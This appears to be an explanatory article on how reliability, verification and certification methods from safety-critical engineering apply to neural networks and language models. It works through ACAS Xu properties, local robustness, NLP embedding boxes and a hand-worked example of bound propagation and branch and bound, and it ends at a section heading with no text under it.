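# Verifying, testing and certifying large AI systems: how computing and electrical engineers approach reliability

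## What engineers mean by reliable and verified, and what a learned model changes

Reliability engineering is the study of how often and why engineered systems stop doing their job, and how to make such failures rarer. In computing and electrical engineering, it developed around machines whose wrong output can kill someone, such as flight computers, railway signals, radiation therapy machines and reactor shutdown systems. Their builders follow a fairly settled routine. They write down what the system must do, build from that document, check the result against it, and show the evidence to an independent reviewer. The record is good. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) equates this to one person flying every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

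A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers (parameters) that a computer has fitted to data, rather than from rules that a person wrote. Large models, such as the language models behind chat assistants, have billions of parameters. The engineers' routine depends on a written requirement and a design that follows from it, and a learned model has neither in the usual sense. Anyone who wants to put such a model in charge of something that matters needs to know how much of the routine still applies.

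### Faults, errors and failures

The standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

The controller of a level crossing has to lower the barriers before a train arrives. One damaged bit in its memory chip is a fault, which can lie dormant for years if the program never uses that bit. If the program then stores a train's speed there and 140 km/h turns into 12, the wrong value is an error. If the barriers come down too late as a result, the crossing has failed. If a second sensor's reading overrides the bad value, the error causes no failure, and most fault-tolerance work aims for that outcome. Laprie, in *Dependability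 and Resilience of Computing Systems*, also counts the failure of one component as a fault in the larger system that contains it.

Faults are either random or systematic, and the two need different treatment. Random faults arise from wear, radiation or chance damage, and they affect one unit at a time. A systematic fault is a mistake in the requirement, the design or the code, so every copy of the product has it. A spare helps with random faults. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if both run the same faulty program, they will fail on the same input, so the spare doesn't protect against that fault.

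### Failure rates and the one-in-a-billion target

The failure rate, written λ, is the expected number of failures per hour (or per mile, or per request). Reliability is the probability that a system works without a failure from time 0 right through to time t. If λ is constant, the system survives each short interval Δt with probability 1 − λΔt, and multiplying many such intervals together gives

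R(t) = exp(−λt).

With a constant failure rate λ of 1 per 100,000 hours, the chance of running for 1,000 hours without failure is exp(−0.01), or 99.0%. The mean time to failure is 100,000 hours, a little over eleven years, but the chance of lasting that long is only 37%.

The formula suits parts that break at random. A systematic fault causes a failure whenever certain inputs occur, so its failure rate depends on how often they occur. The same program can therefore have a low failure rate in one place and a high one in another. This matters a lot for learned models. The National Academies committee describes medical imaging systems that are trained on data from a university hospital and then do worse at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

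The best-known reliability target comes from aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large airplanes, says that each catastrophic failure condition (one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane) should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour or less. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this figure comes from dividing a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours, from all systems together, among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. A thousand airplanes of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would accumulate 90 million hours. A condition exactly at the limit would be expected to occur 0.09 times in that period, so nobody could confirm the rate just by flying the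 airplanes and counting failures.

The FAA treats the number as a guideline that supplements engineering judgment, and it also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. To address mistakes in requirements and design in systems too complex to test exhaustively, the manufacturer may use what the agency calls development assurance. This is a planned process for finding and correcting such mistakes, with more rigour where the consequences are worse. Development assurance covers software, and it is the part of the FAA's approach that a learned model disrupts.

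### Verification, validation, testing, proof and certification

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. Validation checks that the specification is right for the system's real use. Suppose the specification for the crossing requires the barriers to be down 20 seconds before the train arrives. Verification establishes that they always are, but only validation can establish that 20 seconds is enough for a loaded lorry that has already started across. Avizienis and colleagues define failure to include both cases, so a service can fail because it breaks its specification or because the specification described the job badly.

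Testing and proof are both ways to verify a system. A test runs the system on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, which shows whether the system handles that input correctly under those conditions. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that covers every case in the specification, even if there are infinitely many. The proof is about a mathematical description of the system, which can leave things out. Certification is a decision by an authority or independent body that the evidence is good enough for a stated use. Regulators often certify software without a proof that it is correct, and much of the software that researchers have proved properties of is uncertified.

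A verifier is a program that tries to prove properties of a system. Engineers call it sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always settles whether the property holds. A verifier can be sound without being complete. For example, let x be any number between 0 and 1, and let y = x − x, which is 0. A verifier that tracks only ranges treats this as one number between 0 and 1 minus another, so it computes that y lies between −1 and 1. That range contains the true value, so the method is sound, but it is incomplete because it cannot prove that y is below 0.5 and has to return "unknown".

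For neural networks, the choice between complete and incomplete methods is a practical one. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (2025), by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, explains that complete methods search exactly for an input that violates the property, but become slow as the network grows. Incomplete methods use approximations like the ranges above, which scale better but raise false alarms. Engineers can tolerate false alarms, but not an unsound verifier, because a property it reports as proved may not hold.

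### The conventional assurance chain

Work on critical software starts with identifying hazards. For the crossing, these include a raised barrier with a train coming and a barrier that comes down on a car. Engineers estimate how likely and how severe each hazard is, choose safeguards, and turn the safeguards into numbered requirements. Requirement 17 might read, "When a train is 25 seconds away or less, the controller shall command the barriers down within one second." A designer assigns the requirement to a module, and a programmer writes the module. A tester writes tests from the requirement rather than from the code. These tests cover a train 26, 25 and 24 seconds away, and a sensor that sends no signal. Both the code and the tests are labelled 17, so an auditor can trace any line of code to the requirement it serves, and any requirement to the tests that check it. Engineers call this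 process the V-model because they draw it as a V, with requirements and design descending on the left, code at the bottom, and the matching tests rising on the right.

Engineers then check the tests themselves by measuring structural coverage, which is how much of the code the requirement-based tests have run. They might require the tests to run every statement, or every branch, so that each if-then decision has gone both ways at least once. If the tests never run a branch, either a test is missing or no requirement calls for that branch. For the most critical flight software, the tests must also cover the separate conditions inside each decision.

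Code with full test coverage can still be wrong. The value of coverage depends on people writing software in small pieces, each with a stated purpose, where inputs that take the same path are mostly handled the same way. A test at 24 seconds is therefore decent evidence of how the code behaves at 23 seconds.

### Neural networks and language models

A neural network is a long formula arranged in layers of units. Each unit multiplies each number from the layer before by a parameter, adds up the results and one more parameter, a constant, and then applies a simple nonlinear step. The simplest networks consist only of many such units. In the networks that verifiers handle, the most common nonlinear step is ReLU, the function max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, a ReLU unit with parameters 0.5 and −1 and a constant of 1 takes inputs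 2 and 3, computes 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, and outputs 0. With inputs 2 and 1, it computes 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and outputs 1.

Engineers set the parameters by training the network rather than by hand. Training typically starts from random values, then repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in the outputs as a single number (the loss), and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. The loss rarely reaches zero, as the National Academies committee notes, and even zero loss on the training examples would guarantee nothing about new ones. Some theorems bound the error on new inputs, but they rest on assumptions that don't hold in practice.

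A language model is a much larger network, with some additional kinds of layer, that works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. A surrounding program picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same question may get different answers. The program then appends the token to the text and runs the network again. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 such steps, each building on the ones before. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and then train it further for particular tasks, such as answering questions.

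### Where the chain breaks

Suppose the railway adds a camera to the crossing and a trained network to detect vehicles stuck on the track. Engineers can do the hazard analysis as before, because the hazards belong to the crossing. They can also write the requirement "detect every vehicle on the track", but nobody can define a vehicle in terms of pixels. The network learns from labelled pictures instead, so the National Academies committee treats the training examples as the component's specification. Such a specification is always incomplete, since nobody can photograph every vehicle in every light, and it may contain accidental patterns. The committee mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. If the training pictures showed bears in snow and dogs on grass, the system met its specification even though it was detecting snow.

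Engineers also lose traceability. They could trace every line of the old controller to a numbered requirement, but they can't do this for the network's parameters. Training sets all the parameters together to lower one overall error score, so each parameter contributes a little to every requirement and can't be assigned to any one of them. Code review no longer works either, because an engineer can't find the gaps in what the network has learned by reading its parameters.

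Structural coverage is still easy to compute, but engineers can no longer learn much from it. In a simple network the only branch is the ReLU, and a modest set of varied pictures will drive most units both to zero and above it, which gives high branch coverage with little effort. A stricter tester could count combinations of units on and off, but 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and even if most of them can never occur, there may still be far too many to test. A correct result on one picture is also weaker evidence about similar pictures than the result at 24 seconds was about 23. The standard example is a photograph of a school bus that AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012, classified correctly. After a change to the pixels too small for a person to see, it classified the bus as an ostrich.

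When engineers repair one module of a conventional system, they work out which parts depend on it and retest those. Retraining can change all of a model's parameters at once, and the National Academies committee warns that small changes to data, parameters or the deployment environment can have very large effects on behaviour. Tests of the old version were then tests of a different program. The committee also finds that a system working in an open world, where new kinds of vehicle keep appearing, must keep collecting new cases and retraining on them. These findings conflict, because the retraining that the system needs can also undermine its earlier test results. Dolcetti and colleagues call verification a one-time step, but only as long as the model stays the same.

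Adding spares does not solve the problem, because a learned model's mistakes are mostly systematic. If engineers install the same parameters at a thousand crossings, all thousand systems may miss the same oddly painted lorry. All these difficulties are worse for language models, because the input can be almost anything a person can type and "correct" is often hard to define even in words.

### What different engineers accept as evidence

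Several communities work on these problems, and they often talk past one another because they count different things as evidence.

| Community | Evidence it accepts | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal methods | A proof that a property holds for every input in the specification, or a counterexample | Whether the specification fits the real use |
| Dependability and functional safety | Failure rates of parts, hazard analysis, records of a disciplined process, and an argument that ties them together | Design mistakes that slipped through the process |
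| Software testing | Passed tests traced to requirements, coverage, the share of deliberately planted bugs that the tests catch | Inputs that nobody tried |
| Control engineering | A proof, from equations for the machine under control, that it stays stable with some margin, plus trials | Behaviour that the equations omit |
| Hardware test | The share of modelled defects, such as a wire stuck at 0, that a set of tests exposes | Defects of a kind outside the model |
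| Machine learning | Average score on examples kept out of training, compared with rival models | Rare cases, and inputs unlike the examples |

Machine-learning researchers usually start with a data set and measure how often the model is right, while the other communities first state what must hold or what can go wrong and then check how much of that the evidence covers.

The National Academies committee chaired by George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania made this divide its main finding. In its view, the two sides have different methods, standards and cultures, and hardly any contact. Its main comparison is between 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and the 99.9999999% that corresponds to an error rate of 10⁻⁹. In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, Pappas said that in machine learning "people may be happy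 with a performance of 95 or 97 percent".

The two figures are only roughly comparable. The 97.0% comes from a 2019 paper and counts an answer as right if the true label is among the network's five best guesses. It is measured per image, while the aviation target is per flight hour and covers only catastrophes. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, so a 3% error rate would mean 3,240 misreadings, nearly all of them harmless because the next picture corrects them or the object did not matter. But a network that misreads an object in one picture is likely to misread it in the next, so the errors do not average out as independent ones would. There is no clean conversion between the two numbers, and only a very generous one would close the gap.

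The committee wrote about physical systems such as cars, robots and the power grid, not chatbots, and it described the field as of the end of 2024. Models have improved a great deal since then, but better average performance does not supply a missing requirement or make a parameter traceable. In March 2026 the New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, still held that the difficulty of using machine learning in safety-critical applications sharply limited its productive impact.

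The committee proposes to stop looking for the failure rate inside the model. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software with learned components, also advises treating the model as an unreliable part and designing the system to be safe anyway. For the crossing, that could mean a radar beside the camera, or a rule that stops the train whenever the network's confidence is low or the scene lies outside the conditions it was trained for. Safety then depends on whatever detects these cases. The committee acknowledges that if the detector is itself a learned model, it will also make mistakes.

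## Stating the requirement: what can be specified for a learned model

A verifier needs a description of the system, a description of its environment, and a property to prove. Engineers building a conventional controller already have the property as one of their numbered requirements. For most learned models, nobody knows how to write the property down, so verification often fails at the first step. The best-known exception is a set of small networks that compute how an unmanned aircraft should turn to avoid other aircraft.

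### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of a new airborne collision avoidance system. It gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right (1.5 or 3 degrees per second). Its developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table, but the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified flight hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the proposed replacement, 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

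Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ at which it appears, its heading ψ relative to the own aircraft's heading, the two speeds v₁ (own) and v₂ (intruder), the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The developers allowed nine values for the time and five for the previous advisory, and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations, so each network takes only the other five quantities as inputs. It computes a score for each advisory, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

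Katz and colleagues list ten properties that the networks should have. Property 3 is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the own aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". Let y₀ be the score for "clear of conflict" and y₁ to y₄ the scores for the four turns, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. Then the property is that, for all values of the five inputs,

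if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v₁ ≥ 980 and v₂ ≥ 960, then y₀ > min(y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄).

A sensor measures every input, and an aviation engineer who has never seen the network can judge whether the formula makes sense. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the engineers who designed the collision avoidance software wrote the properties themselves. These engineers also had the lookup table, so they knew what the right answers looked like before anyone trained a network. A verifier can try to prove properties this precise.

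Even here, the formula covers fewer cases than the words. Headings run from −π to π, and the formula leaves out an intruder with ψ = −3.12, which is also flying almost straight at the own aircraft. The speeds are a bigger limitation, because the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. They cover 1,800 feet in at most 0.93 seconds, and in that time a strong turn changes the heading by less than three degrees. A proof of Property 3 would show that the network behaves sensibly in this corner of the input space, but would be weak evidence that the aircraft avoid collisions.

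Property 2 had the opposite problem. It required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 networks, but these were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The specification was stricter than the engineers wanted, which is a failure of validation.

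### Images and local robustness

A requirement for the camera at the level crossing is much harder to state. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, and none of them means anything by itself. Nobody can define "vehicle" or "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, because a formula for "pedestrian", for example, would have to cover people in wheelchairs, people half hidden behind a van and people in costume.

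Researchers therefore turned to a property that does not mention pedestrians at all. It only requires that small changes to a picture leave the network's answer the same, which was what failed when AlexNet turned a school bus into an ostrich. The definition, as in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), starts from a network f that computes one score per class, an input x and a small number ε. The network is locally robust at x if

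for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x).

Here argmax is the class with the highest score. The distance ‖x′ − x‖ is usually the largest change in any single input value, so every pixel may change by up to ε at the same time.

Suppose a picture consists of a single number x, and the network scores "vehicle" as 3x and "empty track" as 1 + x. The scores are equal at x = 0.5. At x = 0.7 the network outputs "vehicle" (2.1 against 1.7). Its output is the same everywhere between 0.6 and 0.8, so it is locally robust at 0.7 for ε = 0.1. It is not locally robust at 0.7 for ε = 0.3, because its output at 0.4 is "empty track".

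Local robustness became the standard specification because it can be stated even when the network's full task cannot. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) explains that for inputs such as images and text, writing down what the network should compute is often impractical or impossible, while robustness stays well defined. The engineer needs only a network, some pictures and a value for ε. The property also covers far more inputs than testing could. One benchmark uses colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, and lets each number stay the same or move one step up or down on a scale from 0 to 255. That allows up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁵, different pictures around each original. In August 2026, *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) still described local robustness as the specification in most verification work.

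However, the formula compares the network's answer with its own earlier answer, not with the truth. If the picture at x = 0.7 shows an empty track, the network is robust but wrong. A network that answers "empty track" to everything is robust at every input for every ε. Verifiers usually avoid this by starting from pictures that the network classifies correctly, but a person, not the specification, supplies the correct labels.

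A proof of local robustness also holds only around the picture it started from, and a camera will capture millions of pictures that are not within ε of any picture in the data set. Engineers would like a guarantee over all the inputs that the network will receive in operation, which researchers call the data manifold. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this set usually has no precise definition, so specifications approximate it by small regions around the training examples.

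Finally, pixel distance is a poor measure of whether a picture still means the same thing. If the sun comes out and every pixel gets ten steps brighter, the new picture lies outside a region that allows each pixel to change by only one step, although the lorry on the track has not changed. A larger ε would include it, but would also include pictures with noise that no camera produces and, if large enough, pictures of something else. The right ε can also differ between inputs. Katz and colleagues found that one ACAS Xu network was robust at one point for ε = 0.025 but not for 0.05, and at another point even for 0.1. They concluded that engineers will have to set acceptable thresholds individually.

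Local robustness can't be required at every possible input either, because any network that can give two different answers has inputs near the border between them, like x = 0.5 above, where some tiny change flips the answer. Researchers therefore define global robustness in terms of the scores, requiring that when two inputs differ by at most δ, each score differs by at most some fixed amount. Proving this requires analyzing two copies of the network together, and Katz and colleagues managed it only for small networks.

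Engineers can sometimes state a property in physical quantities even when a network's input is an image. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a benchmark in which a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. Its designers placed a second network in front of it, which generates the image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers representing changes in the environment. The combined network has four inputs instead of thousands, so a property can refer to position and heading, much as in ACAS Xu. But a proof then covers only the images the generator can produce, and the generator is a learned model with no specification.

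### Language and the gap between numbers and meanings

Text adds a difficulty because nothing lies halfway between "robot" and "person", whereas any two pictures have intermediate pictures between them. To use a neural network on text, engineers first need an embedding, a function that turns each sentence into a list of numbers. Verifiers then work on regions of these numbers.

The safeNLP benchmark, which Kaulen and colleagues include in the competition, shows how this works. One of its two tasks is to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, because EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they are not. The other is to recognise medical questions. The designers take a sentence such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and generate variants with the same meaning by misspelling it, changing words or having a language model rephrase it. An existing language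 model, Sentence-BERT, supplies the embeddings, and each sentence ends up as a point in a 30-dimensional space. The designers draw the smallest box that contains the sentence and all its variants. In two dimensions, points at (0.2, 0.5), (0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) would give a box from 0.2 to 0.6 on the first axis and from 0.1 to 0.5 on the second. The property to prove is that the classifier gives the right class at every point in the box.

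The classifier has 30 inputs, 128 ReLU units and two outputs, which makes 4,226 parameters. The proof does not cover Sentence-BERT, which is much larger. The specification is precise, but it covers a region of numbers, while the user cares about a set of meanings. Researchers call this mismatch the embedding gap.

Most of a box can be empty of sentences, because a 30-dimensional box has about a billion corners and only a handful of sentences define it. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured this effect for a classifier of this size without special training. They drew different kinds of boxes, tried to verify each one with the tool ERAN, and counted how many newly generated variants of the sentences fell inside any of the boxes.

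| Boxes | Boxes proved: chatbot questions | New variants inside | Boxes proved: medical questions | New variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube around each sentence, ±0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube around each sentence, ±0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around each sentence and its variants | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The smallest cubes give the highest proof rates, but on the medical task they contain only 10 of 11,209 new variants, so the proofs cover almost nothing that a user would type. Boxes drawn around variants do much better on that task, and Casadio and colleagues report that training the classifier on such boxes makes more of them provable. Still, a result such as "97.86% verified" is hard to interpret without knowing how many real sentences it includes.

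A box may also contain sentences that do not belong there. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase a message in which the user says they like chatting to humans and asks whether the chatbot is one. It produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about whether the chatbot is human. If the embedding placed this sentence inside the box, the verifier could prove that the classifier always misclassifies it, and would report this as a success. Inspecting the box cannot rule this out, because there is no way to turn an arbitrary point back into a sentence.

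### The rest of the translation

Writing the specification is one of five challenges in verifying a system with learned components, according to a list that formal-methods researchers first published in 2016 and have since revised. The first is to describe the environment. If engineers let the other cars in a traffic model do anything, some car can always cause an accident and no proof succeeds. If they assign probabilities instead, they have to get those right. The second is the specification. The third is to describe the learned system simply enough to analyse, even though it may have millions of parameters and keep learning after deployment. The fourth is to build reasoning software that can handle descriptions this large, and to generate suitable data sets. The fifth is to design systems that are correct by construction, so that they do not have to be proved correct afterwards.

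The list's recommendation for the second challenge is to specify the whole machine first. For example, "the car keeps a minimum distance from every object" is a requirement that instruments can measure. Engineers then work out which camera errors would make the car violate it. This is an improvement because many errors would not cause a violation. But the approach relies on an accurate model of the road and the car, so part of the difficulty moves to the first challenge.

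Cordeiro and colleagues attribute another part of the problem to the languages engineers use to write specifications. The standard one, VNN-LIB, essentially lists lower and upper limits for each input and conditions on the outputs. It cannot refer to two networks at once, it has no formally defined meaning, and a robustness property that takes one line in mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB. It also does not cover the processing around the network. For example, many programs shift each pixel value and divide it by a fixed number before passing it to the network. If that number is 0.25, a change of 0.01 in the network's input corresponds to a change of only 0.0025 in the picture. An engineer who overlooks this and sets the limit on input changes, ε, to 0.01 proves robustness only to picture changes a quarter as large as intended.

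Cordeiro and colleagues propose splitting the argument that a program containing a neural network is correct into three proofs. The first shows that the network has some property defined on its numerical inputs and outputs. The second shows that any network with this property, combined with the code that converts real inputs into numbers and numbers into answers, has a property stated in real-world terms. The third shows that the whole program is correct if it uses any component with that real-world property. Two existing tools support parts of this approach. Vehicle can connect a proof about a network to a proof about the surrounding program. CAISAR, a platform built by Alberti and colleagues, can express a property such as "these two networks never differ by more than 0.125" and translate it for nine verifiers.

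Better specification languages would prevent mistakes like the one with ε, which lead to correct proofs of the wrong statement. They would help less with requirements about pedestrians or paraphrases, because the middle proof needs a mathematical statement of what the real inputs mean, and no such statement exists for most images and text.

### Operational design domains and requirements on data

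Engineers who cannot define a system's correct output can still specify the conditions under which it is meant to work. These conditions are called the operational design domain. The term comes from automated driving, where the conditions might be motorways, daylight, dry roads and speeds below 100 km/h. Testers use the domain to decide what to cover, and operators use it to decide when to switch the system off.

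The conditions describe the world, not the network's inputs, so a verifier still cannot use "daylight" as a limit on pixels. The list may also omit a condition that matters. Kaulen and colleagues describe a network trained on German traffic signs that classified 96.45% of German signs correctly, but only 88.17% of Belgian and 81.50% of Chinese ones. The foreign signs were all of types that also appear in the German data, so unfamiliar sign types don't explain the drop. If engineers had listed the weather, light and speed but not the country, the error rate on Chinese signs would have been five times that on German signs, even with every stated condition satisfied.

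Requirements on data are the other common substitute. If the training examples act as the specification, engineers can at least set rules for them. They might require 500 pictures of each type of vehicle in each kind of light, two people to label every picture, and no overlap between training and test data. An auditor can check all of this, which restores some of the traceability that learned models lack. But ten conditions with four values each give 4¹⁰ combinations, just over a million, so most combinations will have no example. The rules also govern how engineers make the network rather than what it does. A data set could satisfy every rule and still show bears only in snow, and a network trained on it could learn to recognize snow instead of bears.

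A company that buys access to a large language model mostly can't set requirements even for the training text, because the developer chose it and the company often can't see it. The company can set requirements for its own test data and for any further training it does.

### A constructed example: reading drug doses

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to read doctors' notes and fill in medication orders (all figures here are invented). Each order has fields for the drug, amount, unit and frequency. A pharmacist reviews the orders before a nurse gives the drugs. The hospital requires that a harmful misreading reach a patient in at most one order in a million. At 2,000 orders a day, that allows an average of one every 500 days.

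"Order" is easy to formalise, because the hospital's software already defines the record. "At most one in a million" looks just as mathematical, and it is easy to write:

Pr(the order contains a harmful misreading and it reaches the patient) ≤ 10⁻⁶.

But a probability is defined only with respect to a distribution. Here that is the distribution of notes that this hospital's doctors will write, combined with the model's own randomness. The hospital can sample past notes but cannot specify the distribution exactly, and it will shift when a new drug arrives or a ward changes its template.

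"Misreading" can be partly formalised. If the correct record is known, ordinary code can compare the model's record with it and treat 0.5 milligrams and 500 micrograms as equal. But the correct record depends on what the doctor meant. If a note tells the nurse to halve the evening dose, the right amount depends on the dose in an earlier note. If it says "50, less if dizzy", two pharmacists might fill in the order differently.

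Whether a misreading is harmful depends on the drug and on the patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines. The hospital could instead use a table of lowest and highest doses by drug, age and weight, and count any misreading outside those limits as harmful. This rule is fully formal and would catch many tenfold errors, but it would miss a 50 mg dose that the model reads as 25 mg if both are within the limits, even if the smaller dose leaves the patient untreated.

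Whether a harmful misreading reaches a patient depends on the whole hospital, including the model. If the pharmacist catches 99 of every 100 harmful misreadings, the model can make one such misreading per 10,000 orders and the hospital will still meet its target of one in a million, because 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶. A formula about the model alone cannot include the pharmacist's catch rate. The hospital would have to measure that rate, which may fall as the pharmacist gets used to seeing correct orders.

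Local robustness doesn't work as a replacement and could do harm. The changes Casadio and colleagues use to generate their variants include repeating a character, deleting one and negating a word. These don't alter what a user means when asking whether a chatbot is a robot. In a medication order, however, repeating the zero turns 50 mg into 500 mg, and a negation turns "give" into "do not give". A model that was robust to these changes would give the same answer to both versions of the order, which would be dangerous.

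The hospital can still state a few smaller properties exactly. The unit must come from an approved list, the amount must lie within the limits for that drug, and the amount must appear as a number in the note unless the note calls for a calculation. Someone has to read the note to decide whether it calls for a calculation, but ordinary code can check the other conditions on every order. An order can meet them all and still be wrong. If the note gives the patient's weight as 70 kg and the model copies 70 into the dose field, the number is in the note, and 70 mg is within the limits for some drugs.

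## Proving a property of a small network, step by step

Once engineers have written a property as a formula, a verifier can try to prove it. Most verifiers build on the same few ideas, and a network with two inputs and two ReLU units is small enough to show them by hand. Both inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between −1 and 1. The two units receive

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂,

and the output is

y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂).

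The property to prove is that y ≤ 2.5 for every allowed input. It holds in three trials, where the output is 2 at (1, 1), 2 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0.5, −0.5), but trials alone can't prove it for all inputs because there are infinitely many.

### Bounding the output

The method requiring the least computation is interval bound propagation, which finds a range for each unit, layer by layer. The sum or difference of two numbers between −1 and 1 lies between −2 and 2, so z₁ and z₂ both have this range. ReLU turns that into a range from 0 to 2, and adding two such ranges gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 4. These bounds are correct, but 4 is more than 2.5, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

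On a larger network, the calculation takes about as much computing as running the network twice, so it works at almost any size. Its weakness, as in the earlier x − x example, is that ranges don't record how quantities depend on each other. Here z₁ can equal 2 only if x₂ = 1, and z₂ can equal 2 only if x₂ = −1, so they can't both equal 2 at once. Ignoring this makes the calculated range too wide, and the excess usually grows with every layer.

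Linear bound propagation keeps some of this information by bounding each unit with a straight line instead of a number. Between −2 and 2, the line z/2 + 1 touches the ReLU function at both ends and lies above it everywhere else. Therefore

y ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which is why the bound drops from 4 to 3. That is still not enough.

In general, if z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 works as a lower bound. If l and u have the same sign, the unit is called stable. It is always on or always off, so it is exactly linear and adds no error. In a deep network, the verifier starts at the output and substitutes these lines one layer at a time until only the inputs remain.

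CROWN and its successors work this way. α-CROWN adjusts the values of α step by step to tighten the final bound, much as training adjusts a network's parameters. These methods dominate the field partly because they run efficiently on graphics processors (GPUs). Other tools enclose the possible values in different shapes, such as zonotopes, which also track quantities that vary together.

Intervals and lines are both sound, because every step can only enlarge the set of possible outputs, but neither is complete.

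### Splitting into cases

The lines are loose because the verifier hasn't determined whether each unit is on or off. Branch and bound removes this uncertainty by splitting the problem into cases and computing new bounds for each one. In the example, the verifier can split on the sign of z₁.

- If z₁ ≤ 0, the first unit outputs 0. Then y = ReLU(z₂) ≤ 2, and this case is finished.
- If z₁ ≥ 0, the first unit outputs z₁ itself. Then y ≤ z₁ + z₂/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3, which is still inconclusive. The verifier therefore splits this case again, on the sign of z₂:
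  - If z₂ ≥ 0, then y = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2.
  - If z₂ ≤ 0, then y = z₁ = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.

The three finished cases cover every allowed input, and y is at most 2 in each of them. This proves that y ≤ 2.5.

For ReLU networks, branch and bound is also complete if the verifier solves the final cases exactly. Once it has fixed every unit as on or off, the network is linear, and standard methods can find its true maximum. If the property had been y ≤ 1.9, the case with both units on would have produced the counterexample x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where y = 2. The drawback is that n unstable units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

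Going through the cases can also reveal errors that trials miss. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, describes a network with three ReLU units that outputs exactly the larger of its two inputs, and another with the same layout but less tidy parameters. The second network outputs 3.049 for (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9), so it also seems to compute the maximum, to within 0.05. One of its units receives −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂, which is positive in both trials. When that unit is off and the other two are on, the output is 1.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ + 0.07. At (10, 0) the output is therefore 10.853, which is more than 0.85 too high.

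A verifier can also split the inputs instead of the units. If it cuts the range of x₂ into slices of width w, then in the slice from a to a + w, z₁ ≤ 1 + a + w and z₂ ≤ 1 − a, so intervals alone give y ≤ 2 + w. Four slices of width 0.5 are enough to prove y ≤ 2.5, but proving y ≤ 2.01 would take 200 slices. The number of boxes to check multiplies with each added input. Cutting each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into four slices makes 1,024 boxes, but doing the same for the 3,072 numbers in a small colour picture makes far too many to check. Tools such as PyRAT therefore split the inputs of small networks and the ReLU units of larger ones.

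The order of the splits matters because a good first split can make many later ones unnecessary. Lookahead branching tries several candidate splits, computes the bounds each would give, and picks the best. If the trial bounds already prove the property when a unit is assumed to be off, as with z₁ ≤ 0 above, only the case where it is on remains. Adding lookahead to the verifiers Marabou and α,β-CROWN consistently shortened verification and let them settle up to 57% more problems.

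### Exact encodings for solvers

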